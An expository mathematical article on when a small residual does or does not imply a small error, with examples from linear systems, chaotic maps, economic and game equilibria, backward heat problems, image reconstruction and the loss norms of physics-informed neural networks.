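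For the ill-conditioned five-equation matrix, 1,000 steps of Richardson iteration guarantee a backward error of at most 0.1%, but they shrink the component of the forward error in the worst direction by only about 0.07%. For matrices that are not positive semidefinite, the usual adaptation of Richardson iteration can at first raise the backward error by a factor as large as the condition number. Dereziński and colleagues give another method that avoids nearly all of this dependence on the condition number.

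### When the data are exact

Wilkinson's argument has no force if the given problem is the only one of interest. The advanced handbook for the HP 15C, a pocket calculator that works to ten digits, has a neat example:

11,713z² − 2 × 735,246z + 46,152,709 = 0.

Whether the roots are real depends on the sign of 735,246² − 11,713 × 46,152,709. The two products are 540,586,680,516 and 540,586,680,517, so the difference is −1 and the roots are complex. Rounded to ten digits, the products are equal, and the handbook's short program returns a real double root, 62.77179203. Lowering the constant term by 0.000085 would make this result correct, apart from rounding. That would be an excellent outcome for measured coefficients. But if the integers are exact and the equation tests whether a line meets a circle, the real root wrongly implies that they meet.

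The handbook includes a longer program that gets such cases right by effectively carrying 20 digits when the two products nearly cancel. It needs more than twice as much memory and much more time. The handbook calls it overkill if any coefficient is uncertain in its tenth digit, and adds that people can hardly ever calculate the coefficients exactly. That is largely true in engineering, but less so in geometry or number theory.

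### When the nearby problem breaks a rule

Uncertain data may still have to satisfy known constraints. Suppose two separate springs have stiffnesses of 1 and 10⁻⁸ and carry loads of 1 and 10⁻⁸, so that each stretches by 1. In the proposed solution (1, −1), the weak spring shrinks under a load that pulls on it. The backward error is only 10⁻⁸, because the formula measures every change relative to the largest entries. But if the loads are unchanged, this solution is exact only if the weak spring's stiffness is −10⁻⁸, and stiffness must be positive.

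A stricter measure, componentwise backward error, compares each entry's change with the entry itself. It is 100% for the spring proposal, correctly showing that the proposal is useless. Zero entries must also stay zero under this measure, so a nearby problem cannot connect parts that the original left unconnected.

Requiring the changed matrix to stay symmetric can also cause trouble. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the right-hand side (1, 1) have the solution (1, 1). For the proposal (1, 1.01), lowering the top-right entry to about 0.990 makes the first equation exact, but the second equation needs the bottom-left entry to stay at 1. If the zeros and the right-hand side cannot change, no symmetric change to the matrix works, however large. Higham and Higham note that this problem disappears if any entry of the matrix may change and the total change is measured in the Euclidean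 norm, because the smallest symmetric change is then no larger than the smallest change of any kind.

They also tested a 10-by-10 symmetric matrix in which each diagonal holds a single repeated value, a pattern called Toeplitz that is common in signal processing. Gaussian elimination gave a componentwise backward error of about 10⁻¹⁶. When the nearby matrix had to keep the symmetry and the pattern, the figure rose to about 3 × 10⁻¹³. An algorithm designed for Toeplitz matrices did no better. An error of 3 × 10⁻¹³ is still far below the uncertainty of most measurements, but the ordinary formula would not have shown the thousandfold increase.

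Breaking a conservation law may matter more, because the effects can accumulate. A simulation that moves water between closed tanks might gain one part in a million at every step. Each step would exactly solve a nearby problem in which a little water leaks in, but after a million steps the tanks would hold about 2.7 times as much water as they should.

Some calculations produce a result that is not the exact answer to any nearby problem. If u and v are two lists of numbers, every row of the table of products uᵢvⱼ is a multiple of v. Rounding the products usually breaks this pattern, so the computed table is not the exact table for any pair of lists. The HP handbook explains that when a matrix A is inverted numerically, each column of the computed inverse is a column of the exact inverse of some matrix near A, but that matrix may differ from column to column. It gives a 4-by-4 example in which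 the computed inverse is about 10% wrong and no tiny change to A accounts for the error.

### When a decision depends on the solution

Suppose an engineer wants heater settings x that bring the temperatures Ax to their targets b. The residual is the amount by which the temperatures miss those targets, so it is the right measure of the settings. With the MATLAB system's coefficients, the settings (0.341, −0.087) miss by at most a millionth of a degree, and it doesn't matter that other settings would also have worked.

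Suppose that x₁ is the load on a bridge, inferred from strain measurements b, and that the bridge must close if the load exceeds 0.5. The true solution of the printed system has x₁ = 1, so the bridge should close, but the computed value of 0.341 would keep it open. If the measurements are rounded to three decimals, they do not determine the load, so even an exact solver's answer would be no basis for the decision. The engineer needs the range of loads that fit the data.

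Wilkinson's conclusion is therefore about the solver, not the use of its answer. HP's *Backward error analysis versus singularities* makes the same distinction. The computed result is scarcely worse than the best one could hope for, but near a singularity that best "may be very bad". In the handbook's words, backward error analysis "may explain errors but not excuse them". Wilkinson wrote in 1968 that a posteriori bounds, which use the computed answer to bound the forward error, are much more valuable in practice than analysis done beforehand.

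### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting point grow exponentially. *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?* (Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi, 1987) considers errors that double at every step in arithmetic with 50 binary digits. After about 50 steps, a computed path should bear no relation to the true path from the same start, and many simulations run far longer.

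A simple example is the rule "double the number and drop the whole part", which takes 0.8 to 0.6. The table follows a computed path that starts at 0.1 and has a residual of 0.001 at every step, meaning each new value is 0.001 higher than the rule gives when applied to the previous computed value.

| Step | Computed path | True path from 0.1 | True path from 0.101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
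| 2 | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.404 |
| 4 | 0.615 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| 6 | 0.463 | 0.400 | 0.464 |
| 8 | 0.855 | 0.600 | 0.856 |
| 9 | 0.711 | 0.200 | 0.712 |

By step 9 the computed path no longer resembles the true path that starts at 0.1, but it stays within 0.001 of the true path that starts at 0.101. Mathematicians say this second true path shadows the computed one.

For this rule a shadow always exists, provided that 0 and 1 count as the same point. If the step errors never exceed δ, we can build one by starting at the end of the computed path and working backwards. Two numbers lead to the current one, and at each step we choose the one nearer to the computed path. Each step back halves distances, so a gap of at most δ plus a step error of at most δ becomes a gap of at most δ. The resulting true path therefore stays within δ of the computed path, including at the starting point.

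The shadowing lemma, due to Dmitri Anosov and Rufus Bowen, covers systems that stretch distances in some directions and shrink them in others. It has three main hypotheses:

- The rule f that produces each step is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
- The computed path lies in a closed and bounded set that f maps onto itself.
- This set is hyperbolic. At each of its points, the possible directions split into a stretching part and a shrinking part, and the split varies continuously from point to point. There are constants C and μ < 1, the same everywhere, such that n steps forward reduce any length in the shrinking part to at most Cμⁿ times its original value, and n steps backward do the same in the stretching part.

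Under these conditions, for every tolerance β there is a bound α such that any path with step errors below α stays within β of a true path, however long it runs.

Many of the chaotic systems people simulate are not hyperbolic, and in these a true path may stay close to the computed one for only a limited time, though that time can be long. For particular settings of the logistic map, x → ax(1 − x), Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi proved that a true path stays within 10⁻⁸ of a computed one for ten million steps.

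Shadowing applies Wilkinson's argument to the starting point, treating it as the data, and has the same limits. If someone measured the starting point to within 0.001, the path from 0.101 is as plausible as the path from 0.1. Shadowing doesn't help if the starting point is exactly 0.1 or if a decision depends on the state at step 9.

A shadow can also be untypical. An ordinary computer carries out the doubling rule without rounding, because it stores numbers in binary. Starting from its stored value of 0.1, it reaches exactly 0 after 55 steps and stays there. Every step has a residual of zero, so the path is a true one. But almost every other starting point gives a path that spreads evenly over the whole interval, so long-run averages estimated from this path would be completely wrong.

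### Approximate equilibria as exact ones nearby

Economists face the same choice of interpretation when they compute an equilibrium, a set of prices and quantities at which markets clear and no one would gain by choosing differently. Their programs satisfy these conditions approximately. Kubler and Schmedders (2005), in *Approximate versus Exact Equilibria in Dynamic Economies*, give a simple example of an approximate equilibrium that is very far from any exact one. They interpret approximate equilibria as equilibria of nearby economies, whose people have slightly different preferences and endowments (the goods and income they start with).

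Suppose a household consumes c₁ this year and c₂ next year, and its best choice satisfies c₂ = βRc₁, where R = 1.05 is the return on savings and β = 0.96 measures its patience. If c₁ is 100, c₂ should be 100.8. A program that returns 101.8 violates the condition by about 1%, but its answer is exactly right for a household with β = 0.9695. No economist knows people's patience that precisely, so treating β as uncertain is reasonable. But if each year needed a different β, the household for which the answer is exact would have preferences that change over time, which the model may have been meant to rule out.

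Kubler and Schmedders prove conditions under which an approximate equilibrium is close to an exact equilibrium of a nearby economy. They apply these conditions to a model with overlapping generations and uncertain production, and to a model of asset prices with infinitely lived investors. In the numerical examples of an earlier version, *Approximate Versus Exact Equilibria* (2003), the bounds were at most ten times the largest error in the Euler equations, which balance current against future consumption.

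These bounds do not limit how far the computed prices are from the equilibrium of the original economy. Kubler (2011) shows by example in *Verifying Competitive Equilibria in Dynamic Economies* that this distance can be large no matter how small the errors in the equilibrium conditions are. He derives an additional condition that guarantees closeness, and a computer can check it when polynomial equations and inequalities describe the economy.

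## Well-posedness and the assumptions that restore a bound

Kubler's examples, in which tiny errors in the equilibrium conditions go with prices far from equilibrium, have counterparts throughout mathematics. The French mathematician Jacques Hadamard introduced the idea of a well-posed problem in the early twentieth century. A problem is ill-posed if it fails any of his three conditions:

1. A solution exists.
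2. There is only one solution.
3. The solution changes continuously with the data, so that small enough changes in the data change it as little as one likes.

If no solution exists, there is no error to bound, but the residual can still be tiny. The equation e⁻ˣ = 0 has no solution, yet x = 20 leaves a residual of about 0.000000002. A program that keeps reducing the residual will return larger and larger values of x.

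If an equation has several solutions, a small residual can bound only the distance to the nearest one. The equation x² = 1 has the solutions 1 and −1. For a proposal z, the distance to the nearer solution is at most |z² − 1|, because z² − 1 = (|z| − 1)(|z| + 1) and the second factor is at least 1. The proposal −0.99 has a residual of about 0.02 and lies within 0.02 of a solution, but its error is 1.99 if the positive solution is needed. The equation x₁ + x₂ = 2 has a line of solutions. A proposal with a residual of size r lies r/√2 from that line, but the residual gives no information about where on the line the wanted solution is.

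A stability constant exists only if the solution changes continuously with the data. To see this for a linear equation Lu = f, suppose the error is always at most C times the residual. Adding g to the data changes the solution by some w with Lw = g, so the size of w is at most C‖g‖ and the solution changes continuously. For linear equations the converse also holds. If every g smaller than some η changes the solution by at most 1, then, by scaling, C = 1/η is a stability constant.

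A finite system with an invertible matrix A has the stability constant ‖A⁻¹‖, so it always meets the third condition. The condition can fail only when there are infinitely many unknowns, as when the unknown is a function, and whether it fails can then depend on the norms.

### A well-posed problem close to resonance

Well-posedness guarantees a linear equation a stability constant, but puts no limit on its size. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation

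−u″ − π²u + δu = f, with u(0) = u(1) = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁸.

In suitable units, this describes what happens when a force shakes a string with fixed ends at a frequency just below the string's lowest resonant frequency. Here f is the strength of the force at each point, and u is the shape of the resulting vibration. Near resonance, a very weak force can produce a large vibration.

The left-hand side multiplies sin(kπx) by (k² − 1)π² + δ. These multipliers are all positive, so the equation has exactly one solution. The smallest is δ, so the stability constant in the root-mean-square norm is 1/δ, or 100 million. For the heated rod, −u″ = f, the smallest multiplier is π² and the constant is about 0.1.

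Let f = (3π² + δ) sin(2πx), so that the true solution is sin(2πx), and consider the proposal sin(2πx) + sin(πx). The extra term is as large as the solution, so the relative error is 100%, but the residual is only δ sin(πx). The relative residual is δ/(3π² + δ), or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

At δ = 0 the problem is ill-posed. Adding any multiple of sin(πx) to a solution gives another solution, and if f has a component along sin(πx), there is no solution. The size of δ therefore measures the distance from an ill-posed problem, much as the smallest singular value does for a matrix. Knowing that the equation is well-posed does not tell us how small that distance is.

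Some equations have a structure that keeps the constant moderate. Wang and colleagues also study −νu″ + γu³ = f, where ν is positive, γ is at least zero and u vanishes at both ends. Suppose u and v are two functions that vanish at the ends, with difference d = u − v. Subtract the left-hand side for v from the one for u, multiply by d and integrate. The second-derivative term contributes at least νπ² times the integral of d². The cubic term contributes the integral of γ(u − v)(u³ − v³), which is never negative because u³ increases with u. It therefore cannot cancel the first contribution. If v is the true solution, it follows that

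‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖residual of u‖/(νπ²).

Wang and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for the equation on a grid. The constant is about 1 for ν = 0.1 and about 2,000 for ν = 0.00005, the smallest value in their tests. If γ were negative, the two contributions could cancel and the equation could have several solutions.

### Running heat backwards

The heat equation, uₜ = uₓₓ, gives the temperature u(x, t) along a rod of length 1 that receives no heat and whose ends stay at temperature zero. Predicting later temperatures from the initial ones is well-posed. The backward problem is to find the initial temperatures from those at a later time, here t = 0.1. For a copper rod one metre long, t = 0.1 is about 15 minutes.

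Any initial temperature is a sum of sine modes, c₁ sin(πx) + c₂ sin(2πx) + …. By time t, the kth mode has shrunk by a factor of exp(k²π²t), so recovering the initial temperature means multiplying each mode by its factor. The table shows the error in the initial temperature that results from a mismatch of 10⁻⁸ in a single mode at time 0.1.

| Mode | Shrinkage by time 0.1 | Initial error from a mismatch of 10⁻⁸ |
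|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.000000027 |
| 2 | 52 | 0.00000052 |
| 3 | 7,200 | 0.000072 |
| 4 | 7.2 million | 0.072 |
| 5 | 52 billion | 520 |

To compute the residual of a proposed initial temperature, one simulates the heat flow up to time 0.1 and compares the result with the measurements. If the proposal is the true initial temperature plus 520 sin(5πx), the result differs from the true temperature at that time by at most 10⁻⁸, which is too little for an ordinary thermometer to detect.

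The backward problem meets Hadamard's second condition, because two different initial temperatures never lead to exactly the same later temperature. It fails the first because heat flow immediately smooths out every corner, so if measurement noise leaves a corner in the recorded temperatures, no initial temperature can have produced them exactly. The problem also fails the third condition, because the factors in the table grow without limit as k increases.

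A computer works with finitely many modes, so its version of the problem does have a stability constant. With five modes the constant is 52 billion, and with ten it is about 7 × 10⁴². Adding modes normally improves accuracy, but here it makes the problem less stable.

### Images that fit their measurements

Gaussian blur, a common kind, acts on a photograph exactly as heat flow acts on a temperature, so undoing the blur is a backward heat problem. Medical scanners pose related problems. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray energy the body absorbs along many lines, and software looks for an image that would give those measurements. The image may fit the measurements well and still contain false detail.

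One reason a small residual can accompany a large error is that some patterns don't affect the measurements. Consider two four-pixel images, one with 5 in every pixel and the other with 6 and 4 in the top row and 4 and 6 in the bottom row. In both images, every row and column adds up to 10. If a scanner measures only these totals, both images have a residual of zero.

Real scanners use many more directions, but hospitals often take fewer measurements to shorten a scan or reduce the radiation dose. The missing detail must then come from somewhere else, such as a rule that favours smooth images or a neural network trained on other patients' scans. A network can add a realistic structure that the patient does not have, or remove a real one. If the change does not affect the measurements, comparing the image with them cannot reveal it.

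The signal from other patterns is weaker than the noise. Suppose the rod's true initial temperature is sin(πx) + 0.5 sin(2πx) + 0.2 sin(3πx). An instrument measures these three modes at time 0.1, and each reading is too high by 0.001. We can reconstruct the initial temperature by undoing the heat flow for the lowest few modes and setting the others to zero. The table gives the Euclidean norms of the residual and the error over the three modes.

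| Modes restored | Residual | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.374 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.0107 | 0.54 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.0010 | 0.21 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 7.2 |

Restoring the third mode reduces the residual to zero but makes the error 35 times larger. By time 0.1 the third mode has shrunk to about 0.00003, so the reading of 0.00103 is almost entirely noise. Undoing the heat flow turns this reading into 7.4, but the true value is 0.2.

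The true initial temperature does not fit these readings exactly either, because its residual is the noise, which has a norm of about 0.0017. A reconstruction with a smaller residual fits some of the noise, and if the problem is ill-posed, this can greatly magnify the noise in the reconstruction. The discrepancy principle, which Vladimir Morozov proposed in 1966, is therefore to stop fitting once the residual has fallen to the noise level. Here it selects the reconstruction with two modes, the most accurate of the four. The principle requires a good estimate of the noise, and it cannot recover the third mode or distinguish between two images with identical measurements.

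### A prior bound on the solution

An error of 520 in the fifth mode would be easy to rule out if the rod could never have been that hot. Suppose we know in advance that the difference w between the proposed and true temperatures had a norm of at most M at time 0. If its norm at the measurement time T is at most ε, then at every time t in between

‖w(t)‖ ≤ M^(1−t/T) · ε^(t/T).

To prove this, write θ = t/T. Apart from a constant factor, ‖w(t)‖² is the sum of the terms cₖ² exp(−2k²π²t), where cₖ is the size of the kth mode of w at time 0. Each term equals

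(cₖ²)^(1−θ) · (cₖ² exp(−2k²π²T))^θ.

By Hölder's inequality, a sum of products of this form is at most (sum of the cₖ²)^(1−θ) times (sum of the cₖ² exp(−2k²π²T))^θ. The first sum is at most M² and the second at most ε², apart from the same constant factor. The resulting estimate is an equality for a single sine mode, and *Notes on unique continuation properties for Partial Differential Equations* (2023), which uses this argument, remarks that the estimate cannot be improved.

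Mathematicians call the inequality log-convexity because the graph of log ‖w(t)‖ against time never rises above the straight line between its endpoints. The bound is an example of conditional stability, a limit on the error that holds only if the solution satisfies some prior bound.

With M = 1, ε = 10⁻⁸ and T = 0.1, the error is at most 0.0001 at time 0.05. The bound rises to about 0.16 at time 0.01 and 0.83 at time 0.001. At time 0 it is 1, which was already assumed.

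A useful bound at time 0 needs a stronger assumption, such as a limit on the second derivative of the initial temperature. *On instability mechanisms for inverse problems* (2020) describes a bound for this case that shrinks only like a power of 1/log(1/ε) and proves that this logarithmic form is the best possible.

The slow improvement comes from a trade-off in choosing N, the number of modes bounded using the measurements. Suppose the second derivative of w at time 0 has a norm of at most 100. The measurements limit the first N modes' contribution to the error to at most exp(N²π²T) · ε. The derivative bound limits the higher modes' contribution to at most 100/((N + 1)²π²), because taking two derivatives multiplies the kth mode by k²π². For ε = 10⁻⁸, the best choice is N = 4, which gives contributions of 0.072 and 0.405 and a combined bound of 0.41. If the measurements were a hundred million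 times more accurate, with ε = 10⁻¹⁶, the best choice would be N = 5 and the bound would be 0.28.

*A new stability results for the backward heat equation* (2009) also finds an error of logarithmic order at time 0 for its method, and shows that a much stronger assumption restores a bound proportional to a power of ε. The assumption is that fine detail in the initial temperature is as weak as if heat had already been flowing for some time before time 0. For example, if we could assume M = 1 at time −0.1, time 0 would be halfway between that time and the measurement, and log-convexity would limit the error at time 0 to 0.0001.

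A prior bound has to come from knowledge of the physical situation, because the residual cannot confirm it. If someone held a narrow flame to the rod just before time 0, the assumption of earlier smoothing would be false, but a smooth reconstruction might still match the measurements at time 0.1.

### Compactness

In 1943 the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov proved a general result of this kind. Suppose the data depend continuously on the solution, as they do for heat flow, and different solutions give different data. If the solutions also lie in a compact set, the solution depends continuously on the data. A set is compact if every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set.

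A set of lists of n numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. For a set of functions, those two conditions aren't enough. The functions sin(πx), sin(2πx), sin(3πx) and so on all stay between −1 and 1, but no subsequence converges. Limiting the functions' steepness as well excludes such sequences.

Compactness helps even if the unknown is a single number. The equation x/(1 + x²) = 0 has only the solution 0, but x = 1,000 has a residual of about 0.001. If we know x lies between −10 and 10, then 1 + x² is at most 101, so the error is at most 101 times the residual.

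Mukherjee and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks. They consider a sequence of networks whose residuals over the whole domain tend to zero. (Residuals at sample points could vanish while the networks oscillate between them.) They assume that the equation has exactly one solution g and that the size of the residual depends continuously on the function. Under these assumptions, the networks converge to g if and only if they all lie in some compact set. The proof that compactness is sufficient takes four steps:

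1. By compactness, some subsequence of the networks converges to a function f.
2. By continuity, the residual of f is the limit of the networks' residuals, which is zero.
3. Since the equation has only one solution, f = g.
4. If the whole sequence did not converge to g, infinitely many networks would stay at least some fixed distance from it. They would have a convergent subsequence of their own, and the first three steps show that its limit would also have to be g, which is impossible.

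Conversely, a convergent sequence together with its limit always forms a compact set.

Mukherjee and colleagues propose keeping networks in a compact set during training by adding a penalty to the loss when an upper estimate of the network's steepness exceeds a chosen limit. For a differential equation, the norm has to include the derivatives that appear in the equation, so their steepness needs a limit too. In a test on the three-dimensional heat equation with 3,000 training points, the steepness estimate fell from 5,357 for a network with 800 units to 204 for one with 6,400. This is consistent with compactness, but results from a few networks cannot establish it for an infinite sequence.

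Another way to impose compactness is to limit the weights, the numbers that multiply signals inside a network. Zuazua (2026), in *The Coercivity Gap in Neural PDE Solvers*, objects that this assumes compactness instead of deriving it from the equation. The weights can grow without limit while the network's output converges. For example, let ρ(x) be the bell curve exp(−x²/2). The two-unit network n·ρ(x + 1/n) − n·ρ(x) has weights n and −n, and it approaches the derivative of ρ as n grows. At n = 1,000 it is within about 0.0005 of the derivative everywhere, so large weights do not by themselves indicate a poor solution.

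Zuazua also gives a bound that does not require bounded weights. It applies if the true solution u minimises an energy E that is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount λ in every direction. Then

‖v − u‖² ≤ (2/λ)(E(v) − E(u)).

Here the energy excess E(v) − E(u) replaces the residual. But the minimum energy E(u) is usually unknown, so the excess must itself be estimated.

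### "Almost" implies "near"

Compactness helps even when there are many solutions. Anderson (1986), in *“Almost” implies “near”*, sets up a formal language for saying that an object almost satisfies a property. He proves that any such object is near one that satisfies the property exactly. His examples include matrices that almost commute, approximate fixed points, competitive equilibria and differential equations.

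If the set of objects is compact and the measure of how far each object violates the property is continuous, then any object with a small enough violation is close to an exact solution. Otherwise, for some distance η > 0, there would be a sequence of objects with violations tending to zero that all stayed at least η from every exact solution. By compactness, a subsequence would converge, and by continuity its limit would have zero violation. The limit would then be an exact solution that lies at least η from every exact solution, including itself, which is impossible.

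The proof shows that a small enough violation suffices, but not how small it must be. Two matrices A and B commute if AB = BA. For matrices of a fixed size and bounded norm, a commuting pair is nearby if the difference between AB and BA is small enough, but the threshold can depend on the size. In 1983 Dan Voiculescu found pairs of matrices for which this difference tends to zero as the matrices grow, although every pair stays at least a fixed distance from all commuting pairs.

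### Approximate equilibria far from exact ones

Game theory has an extreme example. In a finite game, each player assigns probabilities to a finite list of moves. The players are at a Nash equilibrium if none can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own probabilities. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε this way. The number ε acts as a residual, since anyone can compute it from the payoffs and the proposed probabilities without knowing an exact equilibrium.

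For any single game, the mixed-strategy profiles form a compact set, so every ε-equilibrium is near an exact equilibrium if ε is small enough. But Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, construct four-player games in which ε would have to be extremely small.

The payoffs of the first three players encode a calculation that starts with 1/2 and squares it m times, giving t = 1/2^(2^m). In the only exact equilibrium, player 1 makes move 1 with probability proportional to t and move 2 with probability proportional to 2t. Player 4 also chooses between moves 1 and 2, and receives a payoff of 1 for matching player 1's move and 0 otherwise. Since player 1 makes move 2 twice as often as move 1, player 4 should always choose move 2.

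Now suppose player 4 always chooses move 1 and the other players' probabilities stay the same. Player 4 would gain less than t by switching to move 2. The other players have no reason to change, because their payoffs do not depend on player 4. These strategies are therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε below t. But they give move 1 a probability of 1 when the exact value is 0, which is the largest possible error in a probability.

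For m = 10, t is about 5.6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹, and for m = 20 its decimal expansion begins with more than 315,000 zeros. The game's description grows only polynomially with m, so even quite small games can have this property. With three players, the error can be almost as large.

This doesn't happen with two players. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that the number of digits in a sufficiently small ε grows only polynomially with the length of the game's description and the number of digits of accuracy wanted. In a two-player game, the expected payoff of each move is a linear function of the other player's probabilities. Once we know which moves the players use, the equilibrium conditions are linear equations and inequalities, which cannot produce such extreme numbers. With three or more players, the payoffs involve products of probabilities, which make repeated squaring possible.

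This is consistent with Anderson's principle, which applies to each game separately. He also shows that, for a class of smooth functions, the distance to a fixed point is at most proportional to the violation, but the factor can differ from one function to another. The principle therefore can't be used to choose a single ε before seeing the game.

The proposal for player 4 has a negligible backward error, since a bonus smaller than t for move 1 would make it an exact equilibrium. But it is completely wrong as a prediction of what player 4 does at the equilibrium of the original game.

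Some games do come with a usable constant. Their values, meaning what each player can expect to win under best play, form a fixed point x* = F(x*), and the residual of a proposal x is the size of F(x) − x. Suppose that F always brings two points closer together by at least a factor β below 1. The distance from x to x* is at most the distance from x to F(x) plus the distance from F(x) to F(x*), so

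‖x − x*‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − x‖ + β‖x − x*‖, and hence ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ‖F(x) − x‖/(1 − β).

Lloyd Shapley's stochastic games, introduced in 1953, have this property. The game may stop after each round, and if the chance of stopping is always at least 1%, then β = 0.99 and the error is at most 100 times the residual. As the chance of stopping falls towards zero, the bound weakens, as the string's did near resonance. Etessami and Yannakakis note that in a related class, Anne Condon's simple stochastic games, a program can quickly find a point with a moderately small residual, but such a point does not give even a rough estimate of the game's value.

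## The norm in which the residual is measured

A stability constant links one way of measuring the residual to one way of measuring the error. For a finite list of numbers, the choice of norm changes little. With five unknowns, the Euclidean norm of a vector is never more than √5, or about 2.2, times its maximum norm. For functions, the ratio between two norms can have no such limit. A residual that equals 100 on one millionth of a rod's length and zero elsewhere has a maximum norm of 100 but a root-mean-square norm of only 0.1. Residuals can shrink to zero in one norm while growing without limit in another, so a residual can be called small only with respect to a stated norm.

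### Fast and slow errors on a heated rod

The true temperature u of the heated rod satisfies −u″ = f and is zero at both ends. Suppose a proposal v differs from u by a·sin(mπx), a ripple of height a with m arches along the rod. Differentiating twice multiplies the ripple by −m²π², so the residual −v″ − f is a ripple of the same shape with height m²π²a.

The table compares three proposals. The L² norm is the root-mean-square norm, ‖g‖ = (∫g² dx)^(1/2). The energy norm of the error is the L² norm of its slope, ‖v′ − u′‖. Heat flows in proportion to the slope of the temperature, so the energy norm measures the error in the heat flow.

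| Proposal | Error v − u | L² norm of error | L² norm of residual | Energy norm of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 sin(πx) | 0.354 | 3.49 | 1.11 |
| B | 0.01 sin(10πx) | 0.0071 | 6.98 | 0.222 |
| C | 0.0001 sin(100πx) | 0.000071 | 6.98 | 0.0222 |

Anyone choosing by the L² residual would pick A, even though its largest error is 50 times B's and 5,000 times C's. C's ripple is too small to see on an ordinary graph, but it adds four times as much to a squared loss as A's half-degree error. The L² error is still at most 1/π² times the L² residual. This bound is exact for A but 10,000 times too large for C.

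A different norm of the residual removes the exaggeration. Multiply the residual r by a test function w that is zero at both ends, integrate, and divide by the energy norm of w. The largest ratio that any test function can give is the dual norm of the residual, written

‖r‖_H⁻¹ = sup ∫ r w dx / ‖w′‖,

where "sup" stands for the least upper bound over all test functions w. A slowly varying w gives almost nothing when multiplied by a fast ripple, because the positive and negative parts cancel. A w that ripples in step with the residual avoids the cancellation but has a steep slope, which makes the denominator large. The dual norm therefore discounts a ripple with m arches by a factor of mπ.

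For the rod, the dual norm of the residual equals the energy norm of the error. To see this, let e = v − u, so that r = −e″. Integrating by parts gives

∫ r w dx = ∫ e′w′ dx ≤ ‖e′‖ ‖w′‖,

with equality when w = e. The last column of the table is therefore also the dual norm of each residual, and it ranks the proposals correctly. Zuazua gives the same identity for the equation −Δu + u = f on the whole of space, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in each direction. He warns that a pointwise PINN loss is not automatically equivalent to this norm. An L² residual belongs with a stronger measure of error that includes second derivatives, and it controls that error only if the proposal, the equation and the shape of the domain are regular enough.

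If the residual on an interval of length 1 is a sum of terms rₖ sin(kπx), its squared L² norm is half the sum of rₖ², and its squared dual norm is half the sum of rₖ²/(k²π²). *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Industrial Processes* (Bastidas Olivares, Acosta Castrillón and Muñoz, 2026) uses a sum of the second kind as the loss for a network that simulates heat conduction, including the freezing of coffee extract. The factor 1/(k²π²) is easy to omit. The sine functions printed in the paper are not divided by kπ, and without that division the sum gives the L² norm again. The paper's benchmark also uses only the first 20 sine functions, so a residual made only of terms with k > 20 would give a loss of zero.

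The pointwise residual can also understate the error, even inside the domain. Suppose that f = 0, so the true temperature is zero, and let v rise in a straight line from 0 at one end to 0.5 in the middle and fall back to 0 in a straight line. The second derivative of a straight line is zero, so −v″ is zero everywhere except at the midpoint, and integrating its pointwise square gives zero. The dual norm uses ∫v′w′ dx instead of the second derivative and equals 1, the energy norm of the error.

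Smooth networks have no such kinks, but materials with sharp edges cause the same problem. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* describes a heat-conduction problem with sixteen square inclusions, where the conductivity and part of the source jump at the edges. The pointwise residual omits the condition on heat flow across those edges, so it is zero both for the true solution and for the solution of a different problem that leaves out the part of the source that jumps. A network could therefore reach a very low loss with the wrong temperature.

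### A boundary mismatch on a disc

At a boundary, the L² norm is too lenient even for smooth functions. Consider Δu = 0 on a disc of radius 1, with u = 0 on the edge. The true solution is zero everywhere. For the proposal, take

vₘ = rᵐ cos(mθ)/√m,

where r is now the distance from the centre and θ is the angle. This function is harmonic, meaning that Δvₘ = 0, so the residual inside the disc is exactly zero. The only fault is the mismatch cos(mθ)/√m on the edge, and the integral of its square around the circle is π/m, which tends to zero as m grows.

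The energy does not shrink. The squared slope of vₘ is m·r^(2m−2), so

energy = ∫₀^2π ∫₀¹ m·r^(2m−2) · r dr dθ = 2πm/(2m) = π.

| m | Largest mismatch on the edge | L² norm of mismatch | Energy | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.77 | π | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.177 | π | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0177 | π | 100 |

If a PINN's loss were the mean squared residual plus ten times the mean squared mismatch, its value for vₘ would be 5/m, or 0.0005 when m = 10,000. A larger fixed weight would not help, because a larger m would cancel the increase.

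Whether this matters depends on what the calculation is for. A harmonic function is never larger inside the disc than on its edge, so for m = 10,000 the temperature is wrong by at most 0.01 anywhere. That may be enough for someone who needs only the temperature. But the heat flow at the edge is wrong by up to 100, and half of the energy lies within 0.000035 of the edge, where few people would look.

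The norm that matches the energy gives more weight to faster ripples. If the mismatch is a sum of terms aₖ cos(kθ) + bₖ sin(kθ) with k ≥ 1, the harmonic function with those boundary values has energy

π Σ k(aₖ² + bₖ²).

The squared L² norm is the same sum without the factor k. The norm with the factor k is called the H^(1/2) norm because half a derivative multiplies the squares by k, while a full derivative multiplies them by k². Another remedy is to build the boundary condition into the proposal. Bastidas Olivares and colleagues multiply the network's output by x(π − x), which is zero at both ends of their benchmark interval, so no mismatch can arise there.

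### The general two-sided bound

The rod's identity is a special case of a theorem about linear equations. Multiplying the equation by a test function w and integrating turns the problem into finding u such that b(u, w) = f(w) for every w. For the rod, b(u, w) = ∫u′w′ dx and f(w) = ∫f w dx. The theorem needs two constants.

- **Continuity.** There is a number M such that |b(v, w)| ≤ M‖v‖ ‖w‖ for all v and w.
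- **Inf-sup condition.** There is a number γ > 0 such that, for every v, the supremum of b(v, w)/‖w‖ over all w is at least γ‖v‖. The name comes from taking an infimum over v of a supremum over w.

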